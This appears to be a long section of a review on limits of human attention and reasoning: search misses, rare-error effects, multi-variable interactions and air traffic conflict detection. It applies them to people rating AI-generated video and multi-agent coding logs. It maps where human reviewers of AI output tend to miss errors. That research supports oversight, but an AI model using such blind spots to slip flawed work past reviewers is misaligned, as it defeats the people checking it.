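People miss more in plain view when their main task is demanding. Hults and colleagues report a study in which surgeons and trainees watched a video of an operation with a swab left at the edge of the picture. Among those who only watched, 47% noticed the swab, compared with 8% of those who had to count the movements of two instruments. About 90% of each group noticed a stray suture in the centre. A rater who is counting fingers should therefore still see an obvious error next to the hands, but may miss one at the edge of the scene.

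### Searching among more entities

A rater looking for a malformed hand among eight cooks is doing what psychologists call visual search. *How did I miss that?* found that people took longer to respond as the number of items on the screen grew. The increase was steeper when there was no target, as one would expect if people check items one at a time and stop when they find the target.

People often stop before they have checked everything. *A novel, unbiased approach to evaluating subsequent search misses* (Becker, Anderson and Brascamp, 2020) describes this as a quitting threshold, a time after which the searcher gives up and misses any target that would have taken longer to find. If a rater needs half a second per check and gives up after six seconds, they can make twelve checks. That is enough to check the hands of all eight cooks, but only 43% of the 28 pairs of cooks.

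How much extra items matter depends on the target. In an experiment in *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search*, people looked for some targets with a distinctive colour and others with a distinctive orientation. They missed more targets when there were more items on the screen, mainly because they missed more of the orientation targets. They missed very few of the colour targets. A cook with a green face should therefore be easy to spot however many cooks are in the scene, but a wrist bent slightly too far will be harder to find as more cooks are added.

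People also miss more when they don't know exactly what they are looking for. In one experiment in *How did I miss that?*, people missed 3.6% of targets when looking for specific objects and 36.6% when looking for anything in a broad category. Someone checking a video for anything wrong is searching for an even broader category.

### When errors are rare

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are uncommon. Wolfe and colleagues first showed this experimentally in a simulated baggage-screening task. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that people missed 7% of targets when half of the trials contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Trained radiologists and airport screeners show the same effect.

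People seem to miss rare targets mainly because they demand more evidence before reporting one. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. They separated sensitivity (how well a person can tell targets from everything else) from the criterion (how much evidence the person needs before reporting a target). The criterion rose sharply when targets were rare, with an average effect of 1.8 standard deviations, while sensitivity did not reliably change. Smaller studies tended to find larger shifts, so publication bias may have inflated the average.

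Suppose, in a standard model of such decisions, that flawed clips seem worse than clean ones by two standard deviations on average. A rater who sets the criterion halfway between the two averages has a hit rate of 84% and a false-alarm rate of 16%. Raising the criterion by half a standard deviation lowers the hit rate to 69% and the false-alarm rate to 7%. The rater still distinguishes flawed clips from clean ones just as well but misses almost twice as many flawed ones. So a falling hit rate in larger scenes doesn't by itself show that raters have reached their capacity. If they also raise fewer false alarms, they may simply have become more reluctant to report errors.

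The effect doesn't always appear. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift in studies that told people after every trial whether they had been right. They also describe experiments on road hazards and cancerous blood cells in which rare targets produced no reliable shift without such feedback. Raters of AI videos usually get no feedback, because nobody has recorded which videos are flawed, so the laboratory figures may exaggerate the problem for them. But Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tested 60 people and attribute most misses to wandering attention, which could affect raters with or without feedback.

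Once the effect sets in, it is hard to remove. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including slower responses and searching in pairs. Only short bursts of trials with frequent targets and feedback raised detection, but they also raised the number of false alarms.

### When one error hides another

Errors of all kinds are common in current videos. In the lists that Chinchure and colleagues gathered, even the generator with the fewest errors averaged about 2.5 per video, so a rater who has found one error often has another to find. Radiologists have worried for more than 50 years that finding one abnormality makes them more likely to miss another (Adamo, Gereke and colleagues, 2021, *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"*).

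Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Satisfaction of search*, tested this by hiding faint faces in photographs of forests. Each photograph contained up to two faces, and 60 people had to click on all they could find, with an average of 30 seconds per photograph. For 36 scenes, there were three versions: one with an easy face, one with a hard face, and one with both. People found the hard face 58% of the time when it was alone, but 48% when the easy face was also there. Eighteen radiologists did the same task, and their rate fell from 69% to 50%.

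People missed the hard face partly because they stopped searching too soon. Those who missed it searched for an average of 16.5 seconds if they had found nothing, but only 12.8 seconds if they had found the easy face. People who tended to keep looking after a first find also found more of the hard faces (r = 0.54, where 1 is a perfect correlation). Earlier studies disagreed about early stopping, and the time limit in this study may have encouraged it.

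Some reports of this effect are statistical mistakes. Becker and colleagues showed that the usual way of measuring it can show an effect where none exists. It counts only the trials in which people found the easy target first, which leaves out trials in which the hard target happened to be easy to spot. In their example, people find the hard target 65% of the time and the easy one 90% of the time, and finding one has no influence on finding the other. If they find the easy one first in 80% of the trials in which they find both, the usual method gives a rate of just under 60% for the hard target instead of 65%, so finding the easy target seems to have made people miss the hard one.

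When Becker and colleagues corrected for this in two of their own experiments, with a total of 59 people, the effect disappeared. In another laboratory's data, it shrank but remained. Hollingworth and colleagues applied the same correction and calculated that their 60 participants would have found the hard face 55% of the time after finding the easy one if there were no effect, but they found it 46% of the time. The effect therefore seems to occur in some tasks but not others.

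When the loss occurs, it is moderate. Hollingworth's participants missed 42% of the hard faces when there was nothing else to find, and about ten percentage points more when an easy face was also present. In the kitchen, an obvious six-fingered hand would make a rater somewhat less likely to find the apron swap, which would be hard to find even without the hand.

### What hides a change in generated video

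A cut changes the whole picture, so it masks a smaller change just as a grey screen does. It often also brings a new camera angle, which moves everyone to a different part of the picture, so the rater has to recognise each person by appearance. Spak and Nygren cite experiments by Levin and Simons in which people failed to notice that one person had replaced another during an interruption. A fast camera movement probably has a similar but weaker effect, since it also creates motion across the whole picture.

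When something blocks the view, the viewer never sees the change happen. In the kitchen, the only motion near the aprons during the swap is the third cook walking past, which looks normal. Replaying the clip helps less than one might expect. People in the flicker experiments were shown changes to marginal objects an average of 17 times before noticing them, and 17 replays of a six-second clip would take 102 seconds. Replaying is useful mainly if the rater watches a different part of the scene each time.

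Gradual drift, such as a coat that fades from blue to grey over a whole clip, produces no abrupt signal. Evidence from map displays doesn't quite support the expectation that people will therefore miss it more often. Rodriguez, Jantzi and Smith found in *Change blindness* that people were as likely to notice an icon that moved in ten steps of 1.75 millimetres as one that jumped 17.5 millimetres, although they took longer. However, each step was still a small jump, and the viewers knew that icons might move, whereas a generated coat can change with no jumps. Even if drift only delays detection, a rater may not notice it before a short clip ends.

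Changes are easiest to see in a single shot from a still camera, when they happen suddenly and in full view. If a pan disappears from the stove in such a shot, the flash of motion draws the eye to the empty place, but there is no flash to see if the pan disappears while the camera is pointing elsewhere. Changes are also easier to see when people would mention the object in describing the scene, or when its colour stands out from its surroundings.

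When one coding agent overwrites another agent's file, the log gains a few lines that look much like the thousands around them, and no motion draws the rater's attention to them. To notice the error, the rater has to remember what the file contained or go back and check, unless the log viewer highlights the difference.

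## Judging how entities act on one another

A rater can see every entity in a scene correctly and still miss an interaction error, because the error isn't in any single entity, and sometimes isn't in any pair. Suppose a program copies a 2,000-megabyte file to a backup disk every night. The disk writes 100 megabytes per second, so the copy takes 20 seconds, and the program allows 100. Three AI agents then make one change each. One cuts the time allowed to 50 seconds, another doubles the size of the file, and the third switches to a disk half as fast. The copy would still finish in time with any two of these changes, but with all three it needs 80 seconds and fails.

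Any two of these changes would have been harmless. The copy takes 40 seconds with either the larger file or the slower disk, which is within even the shorter limit, and the original limit is long enough for the larger file and the slower disk together. A rater who checked every pair of changes in the log would therefore approve all three.

### Relational complexity

Halford, Wilson and Phillips (1998), in *Processing capacity defined by relational complexity*, argue that reasoning is limited by relational complexity, the number of variables a person has to consider together in one decision. If a diner's choice of restaurant depends only on money, there are two variables, money and the choice. If the importance of the occasion also matters, but mostly to diners with plenty of money, there are three. If hunger changes how money and the occasion together affect the choice, there are four. A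 task's complexity is that of its hardest single step, so counting peas in a box has low complexity however many peas there are.

Halford and colleagues determine a problem's complexity by breaking it into simpler relations and recombining them. If no information is lost, the problem is only as complex as its parts. The backup example loses information when it is broken into pairs of changes. Every pair works, so someone who knew only about the pairs would wrongly conclude that all three changes work together.

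They put the human limit at about four variables, and call it a soft limit because estimates vary. Part of their evidence is a survey of thirty academics and graduate students who had experience with statistical interactions, where the effect of one variable depends on another. When asked for the most complex interaction they could interpret with confidence, ten said two-way, fourteen said three-way and six said four-way.

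Halford, Baker and colleagues (2005), in *How many variables can humans process?*, tested performance directly. They used interactions because these are hard to split into smaller problems. For example, if salt improves hot soup more than cold soup, that is a two-way interaction. If that difference is larger for potato soup than for tomato soup, the interaction is three-way, and a proper description must include all three variables. Thirty academics saw bar graphs of interactions between two to five made-up variables and had to fill in the missing parts of a description so that it matched the graphs.

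Participants were significantly slower and less accurate with four-way interactions than with three-way ones, and they did no better than chance with five-way interactions. *How Much Can Your Mind Keep Track Of?* (2005) reports that they also became less confident as the problems got harder. The University of Queensland's *How much information is too much information?* (2005) quotes a typical comment on the four-way problems: "Everything fell apart and I had to go back." The participants were used to reading graphs of interactions, so most raters would probably do worse.

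The 1998 paper counts the outcome as a variable, so a three-way interaction has four variables, while the 2005 paper counts only the variables that interact. The backup failure is a three-way interaction, so an attentive rater could judge it if they knew which three changes to consider. But a log doesn't mark those three changes, and twenty changes form 1,140 possible groups of three.

People who can't handle all the variables at once may switch to an easier version of the problem rather than get stuck. Halford and colleagues compare them to a scientist who runs an experiment with three factors and then analyses the factors two at a time. Most of the scientist's conclusions will be right, but they will miss the three-way interaction. A rater who checks the backup changes in pairs makes the same mistake and finds no problem in any pair.

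### Objections to the theory

In a commentary published with the 1998 paper, Margaret Chalmers and Brendan McGonigle doubt that people hold several variables in mind at once. They argue that people get the same results with less effort by comparing two things at a time. For instance, someone can put eight sticks in order of length without thinking about all eight at once.

In their reply, *Relational Complexity Metric Is Effective*, Halford and colleagues agree that people work step by step whenever they can, but deny that every problem allows it. Suppose someone hears that John is smarter than Stan and that Tom is smarter than John. The first statement alone means John is first or second of the three, and the other alone means he is second or third. Both statements are needed to place him second.

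Knowing a good method also makes a problem easier. The reply gives this puzzle: if five days after the day before yesterday is Friday, what day is tomorrow? Most people find it maddening, although the equation x + 5 − 2 − 1 = 6 has the same structure and is easy. (With Sunday as day 1, x is 4, so tomorrow is Wednesday.) Anyone who has learned algebra knows the steps for solving the equation, but has to work out the steps for the puzzle, which requires grasping the whole problem. Similarly, checking the backup takes only two easy steps for a rater who knows to divide the file size by the disk speed and compare the answer with the time allowed. The limit therefore matters most for raters who have to discover for themselves how the entities depend on one another.

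Another critic, Juan Pascual-Leone, said the theory has two loopholes: chunking (treating several things as one) and splitting a problem into steps. If people do better than the theory predicts, its defenders can always say that those people chunked or split the problem. Halford and colleagues answer that they have rules for both and have predicted some results in advance, but their rules require a model of how people actually do the task. This weakens the theory as a guide to raters, because two raters who approach the same scene differently may face different levels of complexity.

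The limit might also come from something more general than relations. One of the 1998 commentaries uses ACT-R, a computer model of human thinking in which the elements of the current goal share a fixed amount of activation equally. With more elements, each gets less, so the model becomes slower and makes more errors. This resembles the flexible-resource account of tracking and could explain why people in the 2005 experiment struggled before they reached five variables. In another commentary, Daniel Berch and Elizabeth Foley report evidence, which they admit is inconclusive, that two kinds of reasoning with the same relational complexity are not equally demanding.

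Halford and colleagues exempt vision from the limit because they think its specialised processes handle more information at once. If they are right, the limit should affect a rater reading a log of several agents more than one watching a collision in plain view. But judging a video also involves events the rater can't see.

### Imagining motion that is out of sight

When two balls roll behind a box, a rater has to work out where and when they should come out. In *The capacity limits of moving objects in the imagination*, Balaban and Ullman (2025) studied how many moving objects people can follow in their minds. They ran nine preregistered experiments with 313 people in total. In the basic task, people watched an animated ball bounce around until it vanished, then imagined the rest of its motion and judged when it would hit the ground.

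People's estimates were close to the truth with one ball but much worse with two balls bouncing at different rhythms. A computer model that moved only one ball at a time fitted their answers better than one that moved both at once. If two balls were due to land after 1.0 and 1.4 seconds, a person who imagined them strictly one after the other, at natural speed, would imagine the second landing at 2.4 seconds, one second late.

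Balaban and Ullman then tested other explanations. The difficulty didn't come from having to give two responses. It remained when the balls went behind an object instead of vanishing, and when the researchers simplified the physics as far as they could. Strong cues that the two balls belonged together reduced but did not remove it. According to Harvard's *Researchers uncover surprising limit on human imagination* (2025), people were slightly better with two balls that had been moving in tandem, and far better when both balls stayed visible until they landed. Offering money for correct answers made no difference.

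The researchers had expected a limit of three or four, and the limit for still pictures may be closer to that. A scientist writing in Undark describes an experiment in which a measure of people's imagery fell to chance when they had to imagine about three or four items. Moving imagined objects seems to take more capacity than holding them in mind.

A rater should therefore be able to tell that one ball has come out from behind the box too early, but will often be wrong about the second. Replaying the clip should help with the second ball, but less with judging whether the two balls would have hit each other behind the box, because that depends on where both are at the same moment. Balaban and Ullman measured landing times, so these predictions extrapolate from their results. Raters can also use simple rules, such as "a ball that goes in must come out", which are enough to catch a ball that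 vanishes.

The same problem arises if the camera cuts away after a collision. If a moving ball hits a still one, both may then move while out of view. When the shot returns, the rater has to judge whether both are where they should be.

### Three balls on a track

Three identical steel balls, A, B and C, are on a straight, smooth track. B and C are touching and still when A rolls into B at one metre per second. With real balls, A stops, B hardly moves, and C rolls away at about one metre per second, as in a Newton's cradle. In a generated clip, A stops and B and C roll away together, each at one metre per second.

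| Speed in metres per second | A | B | C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the impact | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| After, real balls | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| After, generated clip | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

A rater who checks the clip one pair at a time will find nothing wrong. A rolls up to B and stops, and B leaves at A's speed, as happens when one ball hits another of the same weight. A and C show the same pattern, with B passing on the push. B and C set off together at the same speed, as they would if something had pushed them both.

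The error appears only when the rater considers all three. Momentum is mass times velocity, and a collision doesn't change the total. Since the balls weigh the same and move in the same direction, A's speed before the impact has to equal the sum of the three speeds afterwards:

u = a + b + c.

In the clip, one metre per second has become two. This equation has four variables, about as many as Halford and colleagues think a person can handle in one decision. However, a rater who knows the rule can add the last three and then compare the sum with the first.

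The rater has to compare the balls' speeds, as well as notice which ones move, to tell the impossible clip from a possible one. If B and C were stuck together and some energy was lost in the impact, A could stop and the other two could roll away together at half a metre per second.

If a hand hides the impact, the real version may still be fairly easy to imagine, because only one ball moves at a time, first A and then C. If a fourth ball rolled in from the other side, two would be moving behind the hand at once. So when a collision is hidden, the number of objects moving at the same time probably matters more than the total number.

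People can also miss an error in a whole scene that they would notice in a single pair of objects. In *Time Reordered*, Bechlivanidis and Lagnado (2016) showed people three objects in a row that seemed to collide. Normally A would hit B, and B would then move and hit C. In their clip, C moved before B did, so B can't have made C move. People still reported that B moved before C, the order that made causal sense. They also picked a clip with the normal order as the one they had just seen. The researchers found that inattention didn't explain these mistakes.

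In *Human Vision Reconstructs Time to Satisfy Causal Constraints*, Bechlivanidis and colleagues asked 607 people across three later studies to indicate when B and C moved. The times they gave shifted towards the causal order, which suggests that the change happens during viewing and not just in memory. *Causal Context Presented in Subsequent Event Modifies the Perceived Timing* reports a similar shift for a ball landing and rings moving. When the rings moved almost a fifth of a second too early, some viewers attributed the movement to wind pressure or magnetic repulsion from the falling ball.

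Raters may therefore not notice when an onion falls into slices slightly before the knife arrives, or they may think of a reason for it. Watching again at full speed probably wouldn't change their impression. A rater who stepped through the frames and compared only B and C would see that C left first.

### Two people seen as one unit

People often perceive two interacting figures as a unit, which should leave them with less to remember than two unrelated figures would. Ding, Gao and Shen (2017), in *Two Equals One*, asked people to memorise separate human actions and ignore any interaction between them. Participants still stored two actions that formed an interaction as one chunk. The effect disappeared when the researchers turned the figures upside down, so it seems to depend on recognising what the figures are doing.

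Interacting pairs are also easier to find. In *Bound Together*, Vestner, Tipper and colleagues (2019) showed 60 students four pairs of men at a time. In three of the pairs, both men looked the same way. The students had to find the fourth pair, who faced each other in half of the experiment and stood back to back in the other half. The 30 students who saw the men upright found the facing pair faster than the back-to-back pair (Cohen's d = 0.63, a medium effect). The 30 who saw them upside down showed no reliable difference. In further experiments, people remembered facing pairs better than back-to-back pairs, and as standing closer together. In *The joint attention grouping effect*, McDonough and colleagues (2025) report that such effects also occur when only the heads are visible.

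Paparella and Papeo, in *Chunking by Social Relationship in Working Memory*, tested whether grouping helps people remember a crowd. They showed participants four or six still bodies, arranged in pairs, for two seconds. After a one-second gap the bodies reappeared, with one pair replaced in half of the trials. In the first experiment, the 20 participants noticed more replacements when the bodies in each pair faced each other than when they were back to back (d = 0.35). Participants still did worse with six bodies than with four.

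That gain was mostly a change of criterion. People answered "same" more readily when the pairs stood back to back, but their ability to tell changed crowds from unchanged ones did not reliably differ between facing and back-to-back pairs. In the second experiment, another 20 people saw poses that didn't form a familiar interaction. Facing pairs did make them better at telling the crowds apart, but only with six bodies (d = 0.44).

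A difference between the two kinds of pair appeared when 27 people had to repeat two digits aloud during the task. Facing pairs made them more accurate with six bodies if the pairs were doing something familiar, such as dancing or fighting (d = 0.57), but less accurate if the poses made no obvious sense (d = 0.42). In a fourth experiment without the digits, people caught more of the changes in facing pairs but also reported more changes that had not happened. Grouping can therefore help people remember more of a crowd, but the benefit is modest and depends partly on what else they have to do.

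Grouping should also make the changes in these experiments easier to find, because the researchers replaced both members of a pair, and in the familiar scenes the new pair was doing something different. Someone who remembered only "fighting and talking" could notice that the fighting pair was now dancing. Many participants in the first two experiments said they had used labels like these.

### Errors inside a pair

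If two cooks chatting at a counter swap aprons, the label "two cooks chatting" still fits, so a rater who remembers them as a unit may have no memory that conflicts with the new picture.

Vestner, Flavell and colleagues (2022), in *Remembered together*, found errors of this kind in memory. People who didn't expect a memory test remembered interacting pairs better than other pairs, but often gave one person's features to the partner. In a second experiment, people who knew about the test could keep the features with the right person by concentrating on each one. Things that merely belong to the same category can get mixed up too. In *The influence of categorical stimuli on relational memory binding*, people were more likely to put an item in another's place when both belonged to the same category.

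Halford and colleagues describe the same drawback of chunking in reasoning. While a person treats several things as one chunk, they cannot access the relations between them. For example, a driver can treat speed as a single number on a dial, but has to go back to distance and time to work out what happens to speed when the distance doubles.

Grouping should therefore help a rater notice errors that change what a pair is doing, such as a handshake that turns into a shove or a partner who vanishes mid-conversation. It is more likely to hide errors that leave the activity intact, such as swapped clothes or faces. It may also hide small gaps between partners. If people remember interacting partners as closer together than they were, a rater may remember two hands touching when they never did.

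The 2022 experiments suggest warning raters that partners may swap features, so that raters look at each person separately. Looking at people separately uses some of the capacity that grouping saves.

A rater reading logs might similarly sum up hundreds of lines as "the sub-agents wrote the function and its tests", which is a single item to remember. That summary would have been accurate even for the run with mismatched file permissions that Li and colleagues described. To find the mismatch, the rater would have to compare the two pieces of code instead of relying on the summary.

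## What air traffic control shows about load and missed conflicts

Air traffic controllers routinely look for one kind of interaction error, a conflict between two aircraft. Each controller watches a block of airspace, called a sector, on a radar screen and keeps the aircraft in it apart. Two aircraft are in conflict if they will come too close both horizontally and vertically at the same moment, usually within 5 nautical miles (about 9 kilometres) and 1,000 feet. Conflict detection means noticing such a pair early enough to prevent this.

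Two aircraft can be in conflict even when both are on their planned routes at normal speeds, just as the onion and the knife in the kitchen can each move convincingly. To spot the conflict, the controller has to compare where the two will be several minutes from now, and 16 aircraft make 120 pairs. A simulator records every pair that comes too close, so researchers can measure misses exactly, which they can't do with most videos.

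Controllers avoid checking all 120 pairs. *The Effect of Automating Routine Tasks on Air Traffic Controller Conflict Detection* (Claudatos, 2018) describes a rule that helps them do this, which assigns odd-numbered altitudes to eastbound aircraft and even-numbered ones to westbound aircraft. If the 16 aircraft fly level, four at each of four altitudes, only 24 pairs share an altitude. If one aircraft climbs from the lowest altitude to the highest, the controller has 12 more pairs to check. Experienced controllers also see traffic in patterns, much as a chess player sees groups of pieces, which they call "maintaining the picture".

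### More aircraft, more misses

In 2001 Metzger and Parasuraman published an experiment on Free Flight, a proposed system in which pilots would keep their own aircraft apart and controllers would mostly watch. Certified controllers handled simulated traffic either by looking for conflicts and giving instructions to prevent them, or by only reporting conflicts with the click of a button. Moderate traffic averaged 11 aircraft and heavy traffic 17, according to *Active Control versus Passive Monitoring in Air Traffic Control*, a set of research notes on the paper. Controllers missed 14.7% of conflicts in moderate traffic and 65.2% in heavy traffic.

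A simple model closely fits these two figures, though probably by luck. Eleven aircraft make 55 pairs, and 17 make 136. A controller who had time to check only 47 pairs, chosen at random, would miss 15% of the conflicts in moderate traffic and 65% in heavy traffic. But controllers don't choose pairs at random, and two figures are too few to test the model.

Loft, Bolland and colleagues (2007), in *Modelling the Human Air Traffic Controller, Part 1*, doubt that controllers would miss 65% of conflicts in a real control room. In experiments like this one, controllers had to report only pairs that would break the minimum distance, and they mostly had to judge this without the prediction tools they use at work. On the job, they separate any pair that looks likely to pass close. The 65% is therefore a poor guide to how often controllers miss conflicts on the job, but the same restrictions applied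 in moderate traffic, so the difference between the two traffic levels is harder to dismiss.

In a simulation by Galster and colleagues that Claudatos describes, controllers in heavy traffic also missed more conflicts and reported the rest later. *Visual search in complex displays* (Remington and colleagues, 2000) reports four experiments in which controllers searched for conflicts, and traffic load had a strong effect in all four. Removing the fixed routes made almost no difference, and sometimes controllers did better without them, although the researchers had expected irregular traffic to be harder. Colour-coding the altitudes helped considerably.

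Remington and colleagues also found strong effects of conflict geometry, meaning the angle between the two flight paths and the time left before the aircraft meet. Loft and colleagues explain that a wide angle or a long time tends to put more unrelated aircraft between the two in conflict. A later experiment with fourteen controllers tested the angle again, with more varied altitudes and some trials without a conflict. Load had large effects on accuracy and speed, but the angle affected neither, even in heavy traffic. This may be because controllers can quickly dismiss aircraft at other altitudes, so the number in between matters less. A rater looking at a crowd has no label like altitude for dismissing the bystanders between two people.

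The effect of load was much smaller in the simulation that Claudatos analysed. Eight retired controllers worked a high-altitude sector in one-hour runs, with an average of 11.5 aircraft in normal traffic and 15.1 in heavier traffic. In some runs, software took over routine jobs such as passing aircraft to the next sector. The controllers marked pairs of aircraft they thought would come too close, but didn't have to separate them. When the controllers did the routine jobs themselves, they missed 5% of the conflicts in normal traffic and 11% in heavier traffic. When the software did those jobs, the controllers missed 3% and 4%.

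Claudatos describes the decline in performance as significant only without the software. However, the statistical test behind this compared how early controllers marked conflicts, and they marked them earlier in heavier traffic. They did so 304 seconds ahead on average, compared with 247 in normal traffic, even though each miss counted as zero. Claudatos suggests that controllers in normal traffic had time to keep watching a doubtful pair until they were sure. Nobody tested whether the rise in misses, from 5% to 11%, was significant. With eight controllers and around ten conflicts per run, that rise amounts to only about six extra misses, so it is weak evidence that routine work makes people miss more under load.

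These results also contradict the simple model. Fifteen aircraft make 105 pairs, and a controller who checked 47 of them would miss 55% of the conflicts, not the 11% observed. The retired controllers' test was easier in one respect, because a pair they marked as worth watching counted as a hit and false alarms didn't count against them. But the gap is too large to suggest a fixed number of aircraft, or of pairs, at which controllers start to fail.

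### Watching without acting

In heavy traffic, Metzger and Parasuraman's controllers reported conflicts almost two minutes later when they passively monitored aircraft than when they controlled them. An aircraft flying at 480 knots covers 16 nautical miles in two minutes. Passive monitoring didn't delay their reports in moderate traffic, and it didn't make them miss more conflicts.

Metzger and Parasuraman's explanation is that controllers who give instructions know the traffic better because they are already involved with it. Their memory results offer some support. Controllers correctly recalled 16.7% of the aircraft's altitudes after active control and 6.3% after monitoring, although the difference was only marginally significant.

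People who only monitor may not notice that they know less. Claudatos describes an experiment by Willems and Truitt in which controllers who only monitored scored lower on tests of recall and awareness, but rated their own awareness just as high. Willems and Truitt's controllers found active control more work than monitoring, while Metzger and Parasuraman's reported no difference in effort.

A rater is always monitoring. Someone rating the kitchen video didn't decide where the cooks should walk, so they have no plan to compare the cooks' movements with. If the results with controllers carry over, this lack of a plan should matter most in crowded scenes, and a rater's feeling of having followed everything is poor evidence that they did.

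### Conflicts between two aircraft and three

Controllers can miss a conflict because they don't see it, or because they see it but can't work out what to do. Navia, Ibáñez-Gijón and colleagues (2025), in *Eye-tracking metrics for estimating workload and characterizing errors in conflict detection*, tried to distinguish these two kinds of error. Twenty-four students with no experience of air traffic control practised for an hour, then worked through six 16-minute scenarios, three with six aircraft at a time and three with twelve. The students reported a higher workload and blinked less often when there were twelve aircraft.

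The researchers examined two conflicts they had built into the busiest scenario. In one, two aircraft would come too close after 140 seconds unless the student intervened. Only eight students prevented this. They had looked at the two aircraft for an average of 36 seconds in total, compared with 16 seconds for those who failed. Most of those who failed gave neither aircraft any instruction, and Navia and colleagues conclude that these students hadn't detected the conflict.

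The other conflict involved three aircraft and would happen after 240 seconds. About half of the students solved it (13 in the paper's results table, 11 in its text). Those who failed had looked at the three aircraft at least as long as those who succeeded (an average of 82 seconds against 69) but had given fewer instructions (0.7 against 2.2). They seem to have seen the problem without working out how changing one aircraft's course would affect the others. This fits the limits on reasoning about several related variables, although the study wasn't designed to test them.

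More students solved the supposedly harder three-aircraft conflict than the two-aircraft one. They had 100 seconds longer to solve it, and both conflicts began at the start of the same scenario, so the three-aircraft conflict may have drawn attention away from the other. The researchers also had to use the students' gaze and instructions to infer what they had detected. Both conflicts came from the scenario with the most traffic and the greatest complexity, so the study can't show whether students would have missed fewer conflicts in a quieter one.

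A rater of agent logs could fail in the same two ways. The rater might never compare two agents' changes and so miss a mismatch between them. Or the rater might read all three changes in the backup example from the previous section several times and still not see that together they make the copy fail. More reading time would help more with the first failure than with the second.

### Why counting aircraft is not enough

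Nine aircraft flying in parallel are much easier to manage than nine flying in different directions. Abdul Rahman (2014), in *Solution Space-based Approach to Assess Sector Complexity in Air Traffic Control*, uses this comparison to explain why the number of aircraft is a poor measure of difficulty. In many experiments, though, the count predicts controllers' workload ratings better than any other single measure. It was also the practical measure for years, and *Dynamic density* (2002) reports that the warning system for overloaded sectors in the United States used nothing else.

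Dynamic density is a score that adds other features of the traffic to the count. Laudeman, Shelden and colleagues (1998), in *Dynamic Density*, asked five current and former controllers what makes traffic hard and chose eight features that a computer could calculate from radar data. They then sat observers behind working controllers in Denver for 24.5 hours to count what the controllers did in every two minutes, such as talking to pilots or displaying an aircraft's route. After dropping two features that added little, they arrived at this formula:

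D = 0.79N + 2.17H + 0.88A + 1.02M₅ + 1.18M₁₀ + 1.85C

N is the number of aircraft. H is the number that turned by more than 15 degrees in the last two minutes, and A is the number that climbed or descended by more than 750 feet. M₅ counts aircraft whose nearest neighbour is within 5 nautical miles, and M₁₀ those whose nearest neighbour is 5 to 10 miles away, leaving out aircraft already in a predicted conflict. C counts aircraft in a predicted conflict with another that is 25 to 70 miles away. The score has no separate term for crossing routes, which affect it mainly through C.

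Ten aircraft flying level, far apart and in parallel score 7.9. Suppose that in another group of ten, three have just turned, two are climbing, four have a neighbour 5 to 10 miles away, and two are heading for a conflict from 30 miles apart. Their score is

7.9 + 6.5 + 1.8 + 4.7 + 3.7 = 24.6,

about three times as high for the same number of aircraft.

The aircraft count alone explained 33% of the variation in controllers' activity. Adding the eight features, all with equal weight, raised this to 55%. In one observation period, the count explained only 3% and the full score 45%. Laudeman and colleagues calculated the formula's weights from half of their data and tested them on the other half. In that test, the score explained 50% of the variation with the calculated weights and 45% with equal weights.

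However, activity isn't the same as difficulty, and it's even less like missed conflicts. The relationship may also be partly circular, because controllers often tell aircraft to turn, and a single instruction can add to both the observers' count and the score. Abdul Rahman adds that weights calculated for one sector may not suit another sector or another group of controllers.

Weights based on controllers' own opinions predicted activity slightly less well than equal weights did. When Laudeman and colleagues asked 65 controllers to rate the features, the controllers gave the highest rating to conflicts less than 25 miles away. This feature had almost no weight in the weights derived from observations, possibly because aircraft under radar control seldom get that close while still in conflict. Asking raters what makes a scene hard could go wrong in the same way, because a feature can be very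 demanding when it occurs and still explain little of the everyday load.

Abdul Rahman's alternative uses no weights and measures the share of possible speeds and headings that would lead an aircraft into a conflict. As this share rises, the controller has fewer safe options. In the experiments, the measure matched workload ratings at least as well as the aircraft count did, but the simulated traffic was simplified and all at one altitude.

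### How controllers keep up

Controllers change how they work as traffic grows, so their performance may hold up while their workload rises. In a simulation by Lee, Mercer and Callantine that Claudatos describes, retired controllers cut back on less important tasks before the busy period began and returned to them when traffic eased. They looked up routes less often and spent less time tidying the labels on the screen. In heavy traffic they also used more altitude changes to separate aircraft. An altitude change takes one instruction, while sending an aircraft around another takes two, one to leave its route and one to return.

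Controllers also save effort by being cautious. Loft and colleagues describe evidence that controllers use only as much information as they need to be sure that two aircraft will stay apart, and avoid precise calculations. An aircraft flying at 480 knots covers 80 nautical miles in ten minutes, so if its speed is uncertain by 2%, its position after that time is uncertain by 1.6 miles in either direction. It is often quicker to separate two aircraft that might pass within 7 miles of each other than to work out whether they will pass within 5.

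Loft and colleagues showed 13 experienced controllers and 7 trainees one pair of aircraft at a time and asked whether they would step in. Both groups always did when the pair would pass within 5 miles of each other. At greater distances, the experienced controllers stepped in more often than the trainees. In an older study by Bisseret that the paper cites, only 30% of the pairs that experts separated would have come too close, so the other 70% of interventions were unnecessary. That 70% is not a false-alarm rate, because it leaves out the safe pairs the experts left alone. The experts had set a low criterion for stepping in because a needless change of altitude is far less serious than a collision, not because they were worse at the job.

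These strategies can lead controllers to miss aircraft. In *Air Traffic Control Specialist Visual Scanning II*, Willems, Allen and Stein (1999) recorded the eye movements of twelve controllers who handled either six or twelve aircraft every 15 minutes. The controllers' measured performance was no worse with twelve aircraft, although they and an expert observer thought it was. With more traffic, they looked at the radar less and the keyboard more. They also settled into looking mostly at the busiest areas, and didn't adjust when an unexpected aircraft entered the airspace. Some noticed it late or not at all. Average performance can therefore stay level while people miss an error in a part of the scene they have stopped checking.

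Controllers also make errors when their workload is moderate. Abdul Rahman cites research from 1977 and 1982 in which aircraft came too close under such workloads. Moderate workload can still involve plenty of aircraft, so this is little evidence about quiet periods. Abdul Rahman also describes a hypothetical curve on which performance is best at medium demand and falls at both ends, with the drop at low demand occurring because people with too little to do get distracted. The retired controllers' results don't show a drop in lighter traffic, but that traffic was normal for the time and hardly quiet.

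### One person supervising several robots

Someone who supervises robots has to divide time as well as attention. Neglect time is how long a robot can work usefully on its own, and interaction time is how long the person needs to get it going again. The number of robots one person can keep busy is called fan-out:

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

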